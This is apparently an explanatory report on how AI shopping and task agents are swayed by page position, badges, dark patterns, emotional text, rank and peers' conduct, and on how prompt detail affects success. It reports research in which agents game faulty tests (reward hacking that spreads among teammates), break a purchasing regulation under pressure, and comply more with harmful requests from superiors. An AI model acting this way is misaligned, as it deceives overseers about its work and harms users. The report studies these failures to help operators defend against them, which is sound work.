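A seller in the top left corner would do very well with GPT-4.1 but slightly worse than average with Claude Sonnet 4. A spot that one model favours in testing may not be favoured by another model, or even by the next version of the same one. The official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed the preview version's row preference, raising the top row's share of purchases of identical products from about 48% to 64%. The update also changed which products sold: a different brand of office lamp became the most popular, and one Fitbit watch's share fell by 25 percentage points. Gemini's preference for the top row then grew between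 August and September 2025, although the model name and prompt stayed the same, while the other two models hardly changed.

These position effects remained when Allouah and colleagues gave the models the same products as a numbered text list without images, to test whether the agents were reading screenshots badly. For Claude Sonnet 4, a product's odds of being chosen were 7.5 times as high in first place as in last, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured third place. The "Overall Pick" badge had a much stronger effect in the text list than in screenshots, and would raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 56% and 73%, depending on the model.

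All these models are from 2025 or earlier. The closest thing to a replication on newer agents is *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026), which measured how content supplied by sellers influences AI shoppers. It found "a strong primacy bias", a preference for whatever comes first. This agrees with the top-row results in ACES but conflicts with the preference for the second product in ABxLab, so which position an agent favors seems to depend on how it encounters the options. The paper also found that agents responded to cues selectively, and that these responses were only partly shared across models.

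### Telling the agent to ignore the cue

Position is a good test for an instruction because a product's place on a randomly ordered page gives no information about the product. Allouah and colleagues added two sentences to the prompt, telling the agent not to let a product's position influence it and to evaluate products only on their description, price, ratings, number of reviews "and perhaps tags". In a third version, they kept both sentences and added "The user is price sensitive."

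The first number in each cell below is the share of purchases that would go to the top row if all eight products were identical, so an unbiased agent would score 50%. The number in brackets is the price increase that a place in the top row would offset. Both come from the published coefficients for September 2025.

| Model | Default prompt | "Ignore position" | "Ignore position" and price sensitive |
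|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78% (+105%) | 74% (+80%) | 65% (+11%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 75% (+97%) | 73% (+75%) | 65% (+7%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% (+40%) | 60% (+23%) | 45% (−3%) |

The instruction to ignore position lowered the top row's share of purchases by two to six percentage points. Allouah and colleagues report a statistically significant reduction only for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Based on their standard errors, the reduction for Claude Sonnet 4 also appears significant, because its top-row coefficient fell from 1.250 to 1.039, a drop of about 3.3 times the standard error of the difference. Even with the instruction, roughly three quarters of the purchases by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 would still come from the top row.

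Telling the agents that the user was price sensitive had a larger effect, though how large depends on the measure. When the products were identical, two of the models still made 65% of their purchases from the top row. But the agents now gave price so much weight that being in the top row could no longer make up for a large price difference. Claude Sonnet 4 would pay very roughly double for a product in the top row under the default prompt, but only about 11% more under the price-sensitive prompt. *A Cue's Hidden Price* recommends making such comparisons in price units, because a raw coefficient mixes the strength of a cue with the agent's sensitivity to price. For a user, the remaining bias would matter mainly among products that cost nearly the same.

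The price-sensitive prompt also nearly cancelled the effect of the "Overall Pick" badge. With Claude Sonnet 4, the badge would raise a product's share from 10% to 23% under the default prompt and to 18% under a prompt to ignore position. Adding to that prompt that the user was price sensitive would keep the share at 10%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share would rise from 10% to 50%, 33% and 13% under the same three prompts. Similarly, Cherep and colleagues nearly eliminated the effect of nudges by telling agents that the user did not trust expert recommendations.

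Telling the agent that the user is price sensitive reduced the effect of position more than telling it to ignore position. One plausible reason is that "ignore position" rules out one basis for choosing without supplying another. If two products seem equally good, the agent still has to pick one, and whatever made it favour the top row before can still do so. "The user is price sensitive" gives it a way to choose between them. The models were also very good at following concrete requirements. When the prompt specified a budget, a colour or a brand and only one product qualified, the newest models almost never chose wrongly.

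This explanation goes beyond what the experiment tested. Allouah and colleagues tried only one wording of each instruction, so a different wording of "ignore position" might have worked better. The price-sensitive prompt always included the sentences about position, so its effect alone is unknown.

Naming a criterion is also risky, because a seller can design a cue to match it, such as the markdown shown to the agent shopping for a frugal Sarah. In an example from *DECEPTICON*, a study of deceptive web pages, an agent compared two air fryers that both cost $882.90. It chose the one with a notice that the price had fallen from $1,669.99, as the better value. An instruction to compare the final price at checkout would be harder to exploit than a general instruction to save money, though ACES did not test this.

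A more direct way to reduce position bias is to change what the agent reads. An operator whose program fetches the page can shuffle the products before passing them to the model. The operator can also request the choice twice, reversing the product order the second time, and treat a changed answer as a sign that the products are too closely matched to separate. Shuffling stops a seller from profiting from a particular position, though it does not improve the individual choice. Allouah and colleagues conclude that removing position bias will probably take changes to the design as well as the prompt.

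### Warning agents about deceptive pages

A dark pattern is an interface that deceives or manipulates people into doing something they did not intend. It might add a warranty to the cart unasked or hide the "reject" button behind "more options", whereas a badge leaves the other options in plain view. Because the user would object to the result, an agent is clearly right to resist a dark pattern. This makes dark patterns a useful test of whether a warning in the prompt works.

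Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, built four websites with 14 dark patterns that they could switch on and off. They ran six web agents, all using GPT-4o in the main test, on 88 scenarios with one pattern each. The agents fell for the pattern 41% of the time, with rates ranging from 12% for Agent-E to 72% for Skyvern. Agent-E's low rate partly reflects its failure to finish most of its tasks. In 66% of its runs, it failed the task and also avoided the pattern, often because it got stuck or never reached the page with the pattern.

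A user wants the agent to complete the task and avoid the pattern. BrowserUse, one of the most capable agents in the test, did both in only 14% of its runs. In another 46%, it completed the task but fell for the pattern. The researchers suggest that such agents clear obstacles quickly to finish the task, and that clicking the large "continue" button on a pop-up is often the fastest way past it.

An agent could also fall for a combination of distractions on one page after resisting each of them alone. When a news page had only a donation advertisement, BrowserUse ignored it and retrieved the first sentence of an article as asked. When the researchers added three other patterns that covered parts of the page, the agent began clicking on things behind the pop-ups and pressed "donate now". This is a single case, examined by hand, but the researchers found others in which a pattern that had never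 worked alone worked in combination.

They then added warnings to the end of the task. A general one read "This page may contain dark patterns, please be wary of them". More detailed ones described common tricks, and the most specific named the trick and how to avoid it, such as which button to press to decline a membership. More specific warnings worked better. With the most specific kind, agents completed 39.4% of their tasks and still fell for the pattern 43.0% of the time. The paper calls the drop in how often they fell for it "a reduction of 31.8%", but doesn't make clear whether that means percentage points (from about 75%) or a relative change (from about 63%).

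This was a small test, with two scenarios and three runs for each prompt and agent. Three of the specific warnings are about privacy settings, but neither scenario, as described, contained any. If the average covers all the specific warnings, it probably understates how much a warning helps when it matches the trick on the page. But users rarely know in advance which trick a site will use, so results for perfectly matched warnings would overstate the benefit in practice.

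*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) is the larger test, with 600 generated tasks and 100 from cached copies of real websites. On the generated tasks, the dark patterns worked on agents 60% to 79% of the time, and on people given the same instructions and no warning 31% of the time. Without the patterns, the agents completed almost every task and never took the unwanted action, so the patterns were the cause.

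Cuvin and colleagues tested a system prompt that defined dark patterns, gave examples and told the agent to avoid the element involved. Across four models, this warning reduced the patterns' effectiveness by an average of 12%. In the best-documented case, GPT-4o, effectiveness fell from 78.5% to 59.6%, still nearly twice the rate for people. Cuvin and colleagues call the benefit limited, and it does fall short of a reliable defence. But the same warnings also raised average task success from 23.4% to 42.6%, a substantial gain from a few paragraphs of text.

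A second model that inspected each page and pointed out the suspicious element did better than a general warning in the prompt. It reduced the patterns' effectiveness by 28.6% on average and raised task success to 58.3%. This suggests that part of the difficulty is noticing the trick on a particular page, which the warning leaves to the agent. Both defences helped most against false urgency and claims of popularity, which are easy to see. They helped less against misleading wording and obstacles that take several steps to get around. On misleading wording, the second model did worse than the warning.

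Agents that noticed the trick often still failed. After a warning, most of the remaining failures involved faulty reasoning. Even without a warning, when an agent was asked whether it opposed "not allowing" a site to share personal data, it could recognize the double negative as deceptive, work out what it meant and then give the answer that allowed the sharing. A warning about deceptive wording would not have prevented this error, because the agent had already noticed the wording.

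In *DECEPTICON*, dark patterns worked more often on the largest version of Qwen2.5-VL (73.7% of the time) than on the smallest (38.5%). Allowing Gemini 2.5 Flash more reasoning before each action raised their success rate from 37.6% to 71.2%. Cuvin and colleagues conclude that capability increases vulnerability. Some of the increase may have the same cause as Agent-E's low score, since the smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of its tasks and probably missed many of the traps. But missed traps can't explain all of it. In one run with little reasoning, Gemini closed a pop-up for an air fryer as "classic marketing" and bought a different air fryer. With a larger reasoning allowance, it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled it as a possible clue that the product was worthwhile and bought the advertised one.

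Studies disagree about which patterns are most dangerous. Cuvin and colleagues found that agents fell most often for obstacles and claims of popularity. *SusBench* (2025) inserted nine kinds of dark pattern into 55 real consumer websites and tested five agents and 29 people. Both groups were most susceptible to preselected options, trick wording and hidden information, and both resisted the more obvious kinds. The results may differ because the researchers built each pattern differently. The disagreement is a reason not to base a warning on one study's ranking.

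### Sellers can adapt to the agents

So far only the prompt has changed, but in a real shop sellers can also change the pages in response to what agents buy. Allouah and colleagues simulated this by picking one product in each category and giving GPT-4.1 its features, a screenshot of the page and the sales of all eight products. GPT-4.1, which had been told not to invent features, then rewrote the product's title. The researchers compared 200 purchases before the change with 200 after it, using the same arrangements of products both times.

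The new title increased the product's share by an average of 2.7 points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most rewrites made no detectable difference, but six of the 24 combinations of product category and buying agent had significant gains of between 9 and 24 points. One desk pad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 after its title was changed to begin with "Large PU Leather Desk Pad, Non-Slip Waterproof Mouse Pad". "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" had come later in the old title. The same rewrite raised the desk pad's share by 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and had no clear effect with Gemini.

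It's hard to call that manipulation. The new title was accurate and arguably clearer, and since ACES has no product pages, the title was the only description the agent had. But the product itself had not improved, which should worry a buyer. Warning the agent about deceptive pages would not prevent this, because nothing on the page is deceptive.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* looks for signs that real sellers already use mecha-nudges, deliberately or not. The paper defines a mecha-nudge as a change in how options appear that systematically influences AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people. Giulio Frey and Kawin Ethayarajh studied more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. About one million dated from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and five million from after it.

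They first had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select or pass over each listing. They then trained a smaller model to predict those decisions, once with the text of the listing and once without it, and measured how much the text helped. Write *Y* for the decision and *X* for the text. The usable information is

*I*(*X* → *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the model's average uncertainty about the decision without the text and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is its uncertainty with the text, both in bits. The researchers balanced the sample so that half the decisions were "select", which makes *H*(*Y*) one bit. A listing text that was useless for predicting the decision would score 0, and one that settled it would score 1.

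Etsy listings from before ChatGPT scored 0.645 on average. Later listings scored 0.143 higher, which is 40% of the maximum possible increase. Controlling for price, reviews, ratings and discounts reduced the difference to 0.117. To test whether the increase came simply from sellers writing with AI, Frey and Ethayarajh had GPT-5-mini rephrase the older listings, which raised the score by only 0.019. Drug descriptions, which follow standard templates, showed no change over the same period. People judged the newer Etsy listings to be about as informative as the older ones.

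Higher usable information means that the agent's decision is easier to predict from the text, not that the listing is more persuasive. The word "junk", for example, made the decision more predictable by making rejection more likely. The data also come from a November 2025 snapshot, so the older listings are those that had stayed up for at least three years, and they may differ from listings that sellers withdrew.

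The timing only partly fits the idea that sellers adapted to AI agents. The score jumped in the first half-year after ChatGPT's release, when ChatGPT could not yet open live listings and sellers had little to gain from appealing to it. It then declined, and rose again after October 2024, when ChatGPT became able to search the web. This later rise would be expected if sellers were responding to agents that could read their pages. Frey and Ethayarajh say that their data can't establish a cause or what sellers intended, and that some sellers may simply have copied successful competitors.

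If sellers do adapt, an operator can't test a prompt once and rely on the result, but would have to retest it on current pages and with each new version of the model. The desk pad's seller needed only the sales figures and one request to another model to gain more than 20 points with GPT-4.1, and could do this again whenever buyers changed their prompts. A warning that names particular tricks will go out of date fastest, since a seller can reword a badge more easily than change a price.

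## How mood, rank and other agents' conduct change decisions

A "best seller" badge reflects what other shoppers did, but it still describes a particular product. An agent's context can also contain text that describes none of the options, such as a user's account of a car crash, the job title of the person asking, or a log of other agents' work. Experiments have found that all three can change decisions. It is harder to show that the agent should have ignored them, because a job title or another agent's result is sometimes relevant to the task.

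### Emotional text

In June 2026, Ben-Zion, Elyoseph, Spiller and Lazebnik published a shopping experiment, *Inducing state anxiety in LLM agents*, in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. According to SmarterArticles' *One Sad Paragraph* (2026), agents running on ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled grocery baskets from a simulated Walmart catalogue with $27, $54 or $108 to spend. In 2,250 runs, 50 for each combination of model, budget and passage, the agents first read an account of a car accident, an ambush, a natural disaster, an assault or military combat. In another 450 runs, they read neutral passages, on subjects such as how a two-chamber legislature works. The researchers then scored how healthy each basket was from 0 to 1, without having told the agents about the score.

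The traumatic passages lowered the average score by 0.105, while the neutral ones changed it by about 0.007. The drop ranged from 0.081 for the assault to 0.126 for the ambush, and scores fell for all three models. The effects ranged from 1.07 to 2.05 standard deviations, where anything above 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

That measure, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual results:

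*d* = (average after neutral text − average after traumatic text) / standard deviation

The drop of 0.105 in the healthiness of the baskets, about a tenth of the scale, is a better guide than *d* to whether the shift matters to the person eating the food. With a *d* of 1.6, near the middle of the reported range, that drop implies a standard deviation of only about 0.066. The spread is small, and *d* therefore large, because one model with one budget and one catalogue fills much the same basket every time. If human shoppers' baskets varied with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same drop would give a *d* of about 0.5. Lowering the model's temperature would probably raise *d*, even if the average baskets stayed the same. A *d* of 1.6 does make the shift easy to detect, since the average basket after a traumatic passage would be less healthy than roughly 95% of the baskets after a neutral one.

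The neutral passages show that extra text alone doesn't cause this effect, but they don't establish that emotion does. An agent that has just read about a disaster might infer that the shopper needs food that keeps well or requires no cooking, and such food often scores worse. Testing a vivid but happy passage, or adding a note that the passage has nothing to do with the shopper, would help separate these explanations. The researchers don't claim that the models felt anything. They describe the shift as consistent with how stress affects people's decisions, a pattern that models could have learned from human writing.

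In an earlier paper, *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, an overlapping team (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues) found that traumatic stories raised GPT-4's reported anxiety and that mindfulness exercises lowered it, though not to the starting level. The basket experiment is stronger evidence about agents because it measured purchases, while the earlier experiment measured only what the model reported about itself.

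By contrast, *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that emotion had no significant effect on average on how often agents chose the profitable decks in a card gambling game. The experiment tested four fairly small models and three agent designs. Agents drew from four decks over 100 rounds. Two decks paid $100 a draw but lost money in the long run because of large penalties, and the other two paid $50 a draw and came out ahead. Before the game, except in the control condition, the model wrote a scene that would evoke happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety.

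Some individual effects were still large in standard deviations. Anger made one agent based on Qwen2.5-7B settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier (*d* = −1.29), but made the same design with GPT-oss-20b settle later (*d* = 0.85). Neither change reliably led to better or worse choices afterward. Ho and colleagues ran each configuration 18 times, which by the usual calculation gives 80% power only for effects of about 0.93 standard deviations or more (2.8 × √(2/18)). They could therefore have missed a moderate effect, but would probably have detected one as large as those in the basket experiment.

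Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. The gambling agents were told to maximize profit and saw their gains and losses after every draw. Nobody told the shopping agents to buy healthy food, so that choice was left to them. The experiments also used different models and ways of introducing emotion, so this explanation needs a direct test, such as repeating the shopping experiment with a request for healthy food.

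### Rank

Burton (2026) reported in an August 2026 Science News article, *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, that lower-status agents in simulated conversations were more likely to follow harmful requests. In a study from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) found the same. They assigned models to 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. One agent then asked the other for something a model should refuse, and the researchers compared conversations in which the requester ranked higher with those in which it ranked lower.

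All six models complied more often with a superior than with a subordinate, by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points. GPT-4.1 complied 9.8% of the time with a superior and 6.1% with a subordinate, and GPT-5 complied 7.4% and 5.2% of the time. The differences are small in points, but the higher rates are roughly 30% to 60% above the lower ones. They are also imprecise. For Qwen 2.5 7B, one table gives a gap of 3.4 points and another gives 1.8. The test had no condition with two agents of equal rank, so it can't show whether a superior's request raised compliance or a subordinate's request lowered it.

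A model in this experiment was writing the part of a teacher or a sous chef. It may have complied because the character plausibly would, which is different from an agent deferring to a real superior while doing its own job. The scoring could also have contributed to the result. GPT-5 judged whether each reply complied, and human annotators agreed with it only about four times in five. The conversation often showed who outranked whom, so GPT-5 might have judged a subordinate's reply as more compliant for that reason, whereas random errors would not favour either condition. Any harmful content the model did produce would still concern an operator, even if the model was playing a part.

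When Vijjini and colleagues defined harmful compliance in the prompt and told the models to avoid it, GPT-5's rate of harmful compliance fell sharply, to 0.2% for requests from subordinates and 0.3% for requests from superiors. Llama 3.1 8B still complied 5.3% of the time with subordinates and 6.8% of the time with superiors.

Telling an agent that it is senior can make it defer less to its partner. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano deferred to its partner 76% of the time when the two had equal status and 37% when the prompt gave it high status. An agent described as senior might therefore ignore a partner with useful information. The same paper found that models were less susceptible than people to status unrelated to competence.

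In a workplace, rank often comes with a right to decide, which makes its effect harder to interpret. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing agents for a company. The prompt mentioned an environmental regulation on large purchases, and the cheapest certified supplier cost $5,200, against $2,800 for the cheapest uncertified one. When the prompt also included a manager's authorization to use any supplier, certified purchases fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine. This is a failure, because a manager can't waive a state regulation. But the agents may have been following what looked like a legitimate instruction, in which case the result is weak evidence of how a job title alone affects them.

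Employees who asserted their authority influenced some models less than employees with a deadline. With a small fine and a mildly worded regulation, GPT-OSS-120B chose a certified supplier in 67% of runs when an employee said they knew the rule and the decision was theirs. When the employee said the purchase was urgent, the rate fell to 9%, and no other model exceeded that. The deadline doesn't explain all of those low rates, because Grok 4.1 Fast complied in only 8% of runs under the same regulation and fine with no pressure.

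### What other agents did

Okamoto and colleagues also told agents what had happened to a peer company. When the fine was small, news that a peer had been penalized raised Grok's rate of certified purchases from 8% to 92% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 12% to 80%. News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly lowered the rate in only two models. Some response is reasonable, because a peer's fine is evidence that the authorities enforce the rule.

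Breaking an explicit rule because a teammate did is harder to defend. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, with 17 preregistered experiments and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input. This is a form of reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a passing score.

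Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That contrast exaggerates what one cheat does. In these live teams, agents that saw a cheat may have been working on problems that were easier to cheat on. The team instructions also included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. A later experiment provides a fairer control because Vaid planted the cheats and varied only their number:

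| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One accepted cheat therefore raised cheating by 41 to 77 points, though not in every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model's good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

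Rejecting the cheat did not stop other agents from cheating. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate lowered cheating from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat (34%) also cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations. An "accepted" label may act as permission, which fits the drop when only the label changed. The code also shows the agent how to pass the faulty test, which every honest solution had failed. Lone agents that saw a working cheat with no author and no label cheated in 12 of 60 runs, up from 4 of 60. Rejecting the code removes the apparent permission but leaves the method in the file for the next agent to read. An operator could delete rejected code from the shared record, though Vaid has not yet tested whether that stops the cheating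 from spreading.

Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, when the planted honest agents posted no warnings, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

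Group size does not explain this, because almost no agents in teams of 256 cheated when the record was empty. Seeing honest teammates fail explains a little of it, since 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest failures and no cheats. The more serious weakness is the small number of problems. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem, so the network result shows that cheating can spread this way but provides little evidence of how often it would. Because neighbours influence one another, it is also safer to treat the sample as 12 networks than as thousands of agents.

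Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% cheated if it marked the cheat as accepted. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

### Adding irrelevant text to a test

An operator can check for such effects by adding text that should make no difference and seeing whether the agent's decisions change. For the headphones task, the operator keeps the product pages and the request the same in every run. The operator adds nothing in one set of runs, a neutral passage in another, and in a third a passage of the same length that resembles what the agent will encounter in use, such as an angry email or a message signed by a director.

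Added text can change individual decisions even when the average result barely moves. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) put irrelevant text before benchmark questions and found that GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by no more than 0.9%, but performance fell sharply on some questions and rose on others. Similarly, when a shopping agent chooses between pairs of headphones, added text might raise how often it picks the cheaper ones from 50% to 80% in one pair and lower it from 50% to 20% in another, for an average change of zero. An operator can detect these changes by averaging the size of the change in each pair, ignoring its sign.

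That figure will be above zero even if the added text has no effect. With 100 runs per condition and shares near 50%, chance alone produces an average difference of nearly 6 percentage points. The simplest safeguard is to run the condition without added text twice and use the difference between the two batches as a baseline.

A change in choices is also not always a mistake. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) separates shifts in preference from shifts toward a wrong answer by giving the model explicit selection rules. The operator can do the same by including some tasks with one correct choice, such as the identical listings where one costs 1% less. If an angry email makes the agent pay more for the same product, that is an error. If the email changes which of two equally good pairs the agent buys, the user may not mind, but the operator learns that the prompt doesn't determine that choice.

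If these cues do change an agent's decisions, the operator can start the task in a new session and pass on only the facts the task requires. In Vaid's experiments, after agents had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record.

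## How specific to make the instruction

An agent in a new session knows only what the operator passes on. In recent experiments, agents succeeded far more often when the prompt stated every requirement of the task. Step-by-step directions and long files of background information made little difference to success, although some of them changed how long the work took or what it cost. Agents also miss more rules as the list of rules grows.

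### Five things a prompt can specify

A prompt can describe one part of a task in detail and leave out others. The goal is the result the user wants, and the constraints are conditions that any acceptable result must meet. The method is how the agent should do the work. The stopping point is when the work is finished, and the permissions are what the agent may do without asking, such as spend money. The table shows the headphones request at four levels of detail, each adding to the one above it.

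| Request | What it specifies | What the agent must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy headphones for Sarah." | A bare goal | What they are for, the price limit, how to compare them, when to stop looking, whether to check before paying |
| "Buy Sarah wireless headphones for video calls in a shared office." | A fuller goal | The price limit, how to compare them, when to stop looking, whether to check before paying |
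| "... They must have a microphone, cost at most $120 with delivery and be returnable. Put the best pair in the cart, then stop and ask me before paying." | Constraints, a stopping point and permissions | How to search, and how to weigh comfort against sound |
| "... Search for 'wireless headset', filter by price, open the first five results and pick the highest rated." | A method | What to do when a step fails, for instance if the shop has no price filter |

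Only the user can supply the price limit and the rule about paying. The agent could work out the search steps itself, and one of those steps might do harm. Opening only the first five results limits the agent to the headphones the shop lists first, which is a poor idea when sellers can pay for a higher position.

### Agents with and without a task

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) tested what agents do when the prompt leaves out even the goal. They built four folders of public-service records, covering a city's participatory budget, hospital staffing, a college course catalog and waterway monitoring. Each folder contained unfinished work, such as a pending review or a gap in the data, that an agent could complete using the files. Nothing in the folders changed during a run unless the agent changed it.

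Ten models ran 15 times in each folder under each of four prompts, for 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns each. Three prompts gave no task: "Do what you want.", "Explore the environment and decide what to do." and "You have no assigned task." The fourth was "Create a short text file summarizing the files in the directory."

Without a task, agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but wrote something or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. In 80.3% of these runs, the agent wrote no file and kept going until it ran out of turns or time. The share of runs that produced something ranged from 0% for Gemma 3 12B to 90% for Apertus 8B, which mostly wrote filler. With the summary task, agents produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only 50.0%.

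Doing nothing is a reasonable response to "You have no assigned task", so the low figure isn't simply a failure rate. In about a third of the runs without a task, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction. It couldn't ask for one because none of its seven possible actions sent a message to a user.

The researchers then tried a prompt closer to what a busy manager might write, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." The nine models they could rerun behaved almost as they had without a task, producing something in 19% of runs and working on the unfinished business in 3.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced Claude Sonnet 4 in this test, worked on it in 87% of runs, but in 35% it left a file that contradicted the records. The other models are small or fairly old, so more recent agents may well take the initiative more often, but the Claude result suggests that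 someone would have to check their work.

The summary task gave agents a clear goal but did not tell them to open the subfolders where the records were, so an agent could arguably satisfy the wording by describing the top folder. It also did not say explicitly when to stop. In two runs that the researchers describe, DeepSeek V3 finished in three turns, while Llama 3.1 8B kept rewriting its summary for all fifty. An instruction such as "read every file under data, write one summary and finish" might have fixed both problems, though nobody tested it. The rates also shifted when the researchers reworded the prompts for two of the models, so the exact percentages matter less than the contrast between having a task and not having one.

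### Missing requirements and clarifying questions

Most real requests name a task but leave out some of what it requires. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose online checkout keeps timing out and who asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that timed-out payments have usually gone through, so an agent that does exactly what the user asked will charge customers twice.

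The researchers built 64 software and research tasks of this kind. Each had five requirements, and an agent had to meet all five to succeed. It could discover all of them from the code, the records or its own test runs. One version of the instruction listed all five. The other contained only what a user with a partial understanding would write. It covered at most two requirements, and in 39% of tasks it covered none.

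GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 64.1% of tasks with the full instruction and 10.9% with the partial one. MiMo-v2.6-Pro did best with the partial instruction, at 28.1%, down from 81.3% with the full one. All eight frontier models lost between 53 and 67 percentage points. The losses look larger because a task counted as a success only if the agent met every requirement. The share of requirements that GPT-5.6 Sol met fell less steeply, from 88.8% to 48.8%. The researchers also designed the partial instructions to omit things that mattered, so these figures don't estimate the loss on an ordinary request. Still, in 100 real coding sessions that the team analyzed, 56% of first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred about half of the useful later additions from the project itself.

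The system prompt also affected how many requirements agents met. One version told them to treat the instruction as the complete specification, and another told them to treat it as evidence of what the user needed and to inspect the project. The share of requirements that the frontier models met was 16 to 34 percentage points lower with the first version. Telling agents to write a plan first did not raise the success rate of any of the three models tested, and two met fewer requirements, because they often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

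Agents often had access to the information they failed to use. In 21 of 100 failed runs that the researchers examined, the agent's own test output showed the problem, but the agent never fixed it. In another 25, the agent followed a rule it had made up instead of the one documented in the project. Operators therefore can't assume that an agent will act on a requirement just because the project files contain it.

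An agent can also ask the user for missing details. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 reports of software bugs and feature requests, which GPT-4o shortened until they lacked the details needed for a fix. Agents built on six models received the full report, the short one, or the short one with a prompt that required them to question a simulated user. When Claude Sonnet 4 had the short reports and asked questions, it reached 89% of its success rate with the full reports. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached about 80%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per report, and its average run grew from 65 steps to 75. The simulated user knew which files needed changing and was probably more cooperative than a real person, so the benefit in practice may be smaller.

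Agents almost never asked questions unless explicitly prompted to, and permission alone was not always enough. When the prompt merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked none on 44% of the short reports. When the prompt stressed that success depended on having every detail, that figure fell to 18%, and the model asked needlessly on only 3% of the complete reports. With the same emphasis, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on 93% of the complete reports, while Qwen 3 Coder asked none under any of the three wordings. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, but the differences among them are a reason to test an instruction about asking questions before relying on it.

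The two Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. A shopping agent could do the same. It can look up whether a pair has a microphone, but it has to ask how much Sarah's friend wants to spend.

Indirect wording may also cause failures. *ElderBench* (2026) found that phone agents succeeded less often on requests that described a problem without naming an action, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it". This is only an association, and the tasks themselves may explain part of it, since agents had more difficulty changing a phone's settings than looking up information.

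### Step-by-step directions and instruction files

If missing requirements are so costly, it's tempting to write down everything, including how to do the work. Three studies measured what that adds.

In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 169 tasks in ten phone apps. Each model did every task twice, once with a short statement of the goal and once with directions along a route that the researchers had checked by hand. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) made a similar comparison with GPT-5.4 on 176 tasks in graphical applications.

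Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, studied instruction files for coding agents. These files, often named AGENTS.md, describe a software project's code and conventions, and the agent reads them along with its task. Four agents worked on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from lesser-known ones. They had no file, a model-generated file or, for the lesser-known projects, the file that the project's developers had written.

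| What the prompt added | Success | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in phone apps (Zhang and colleagues) | 35.2% → 34.4% | Not reported |
| Directions in graphical applications (*GUI vs. CLI*) | 59.7% → 60.2% | Time down 21% |
| Model-written files (Gloaguen and colleagues) | Down 0.5% and 2% on the two sets of tasks | Cost up 20% and 23% |
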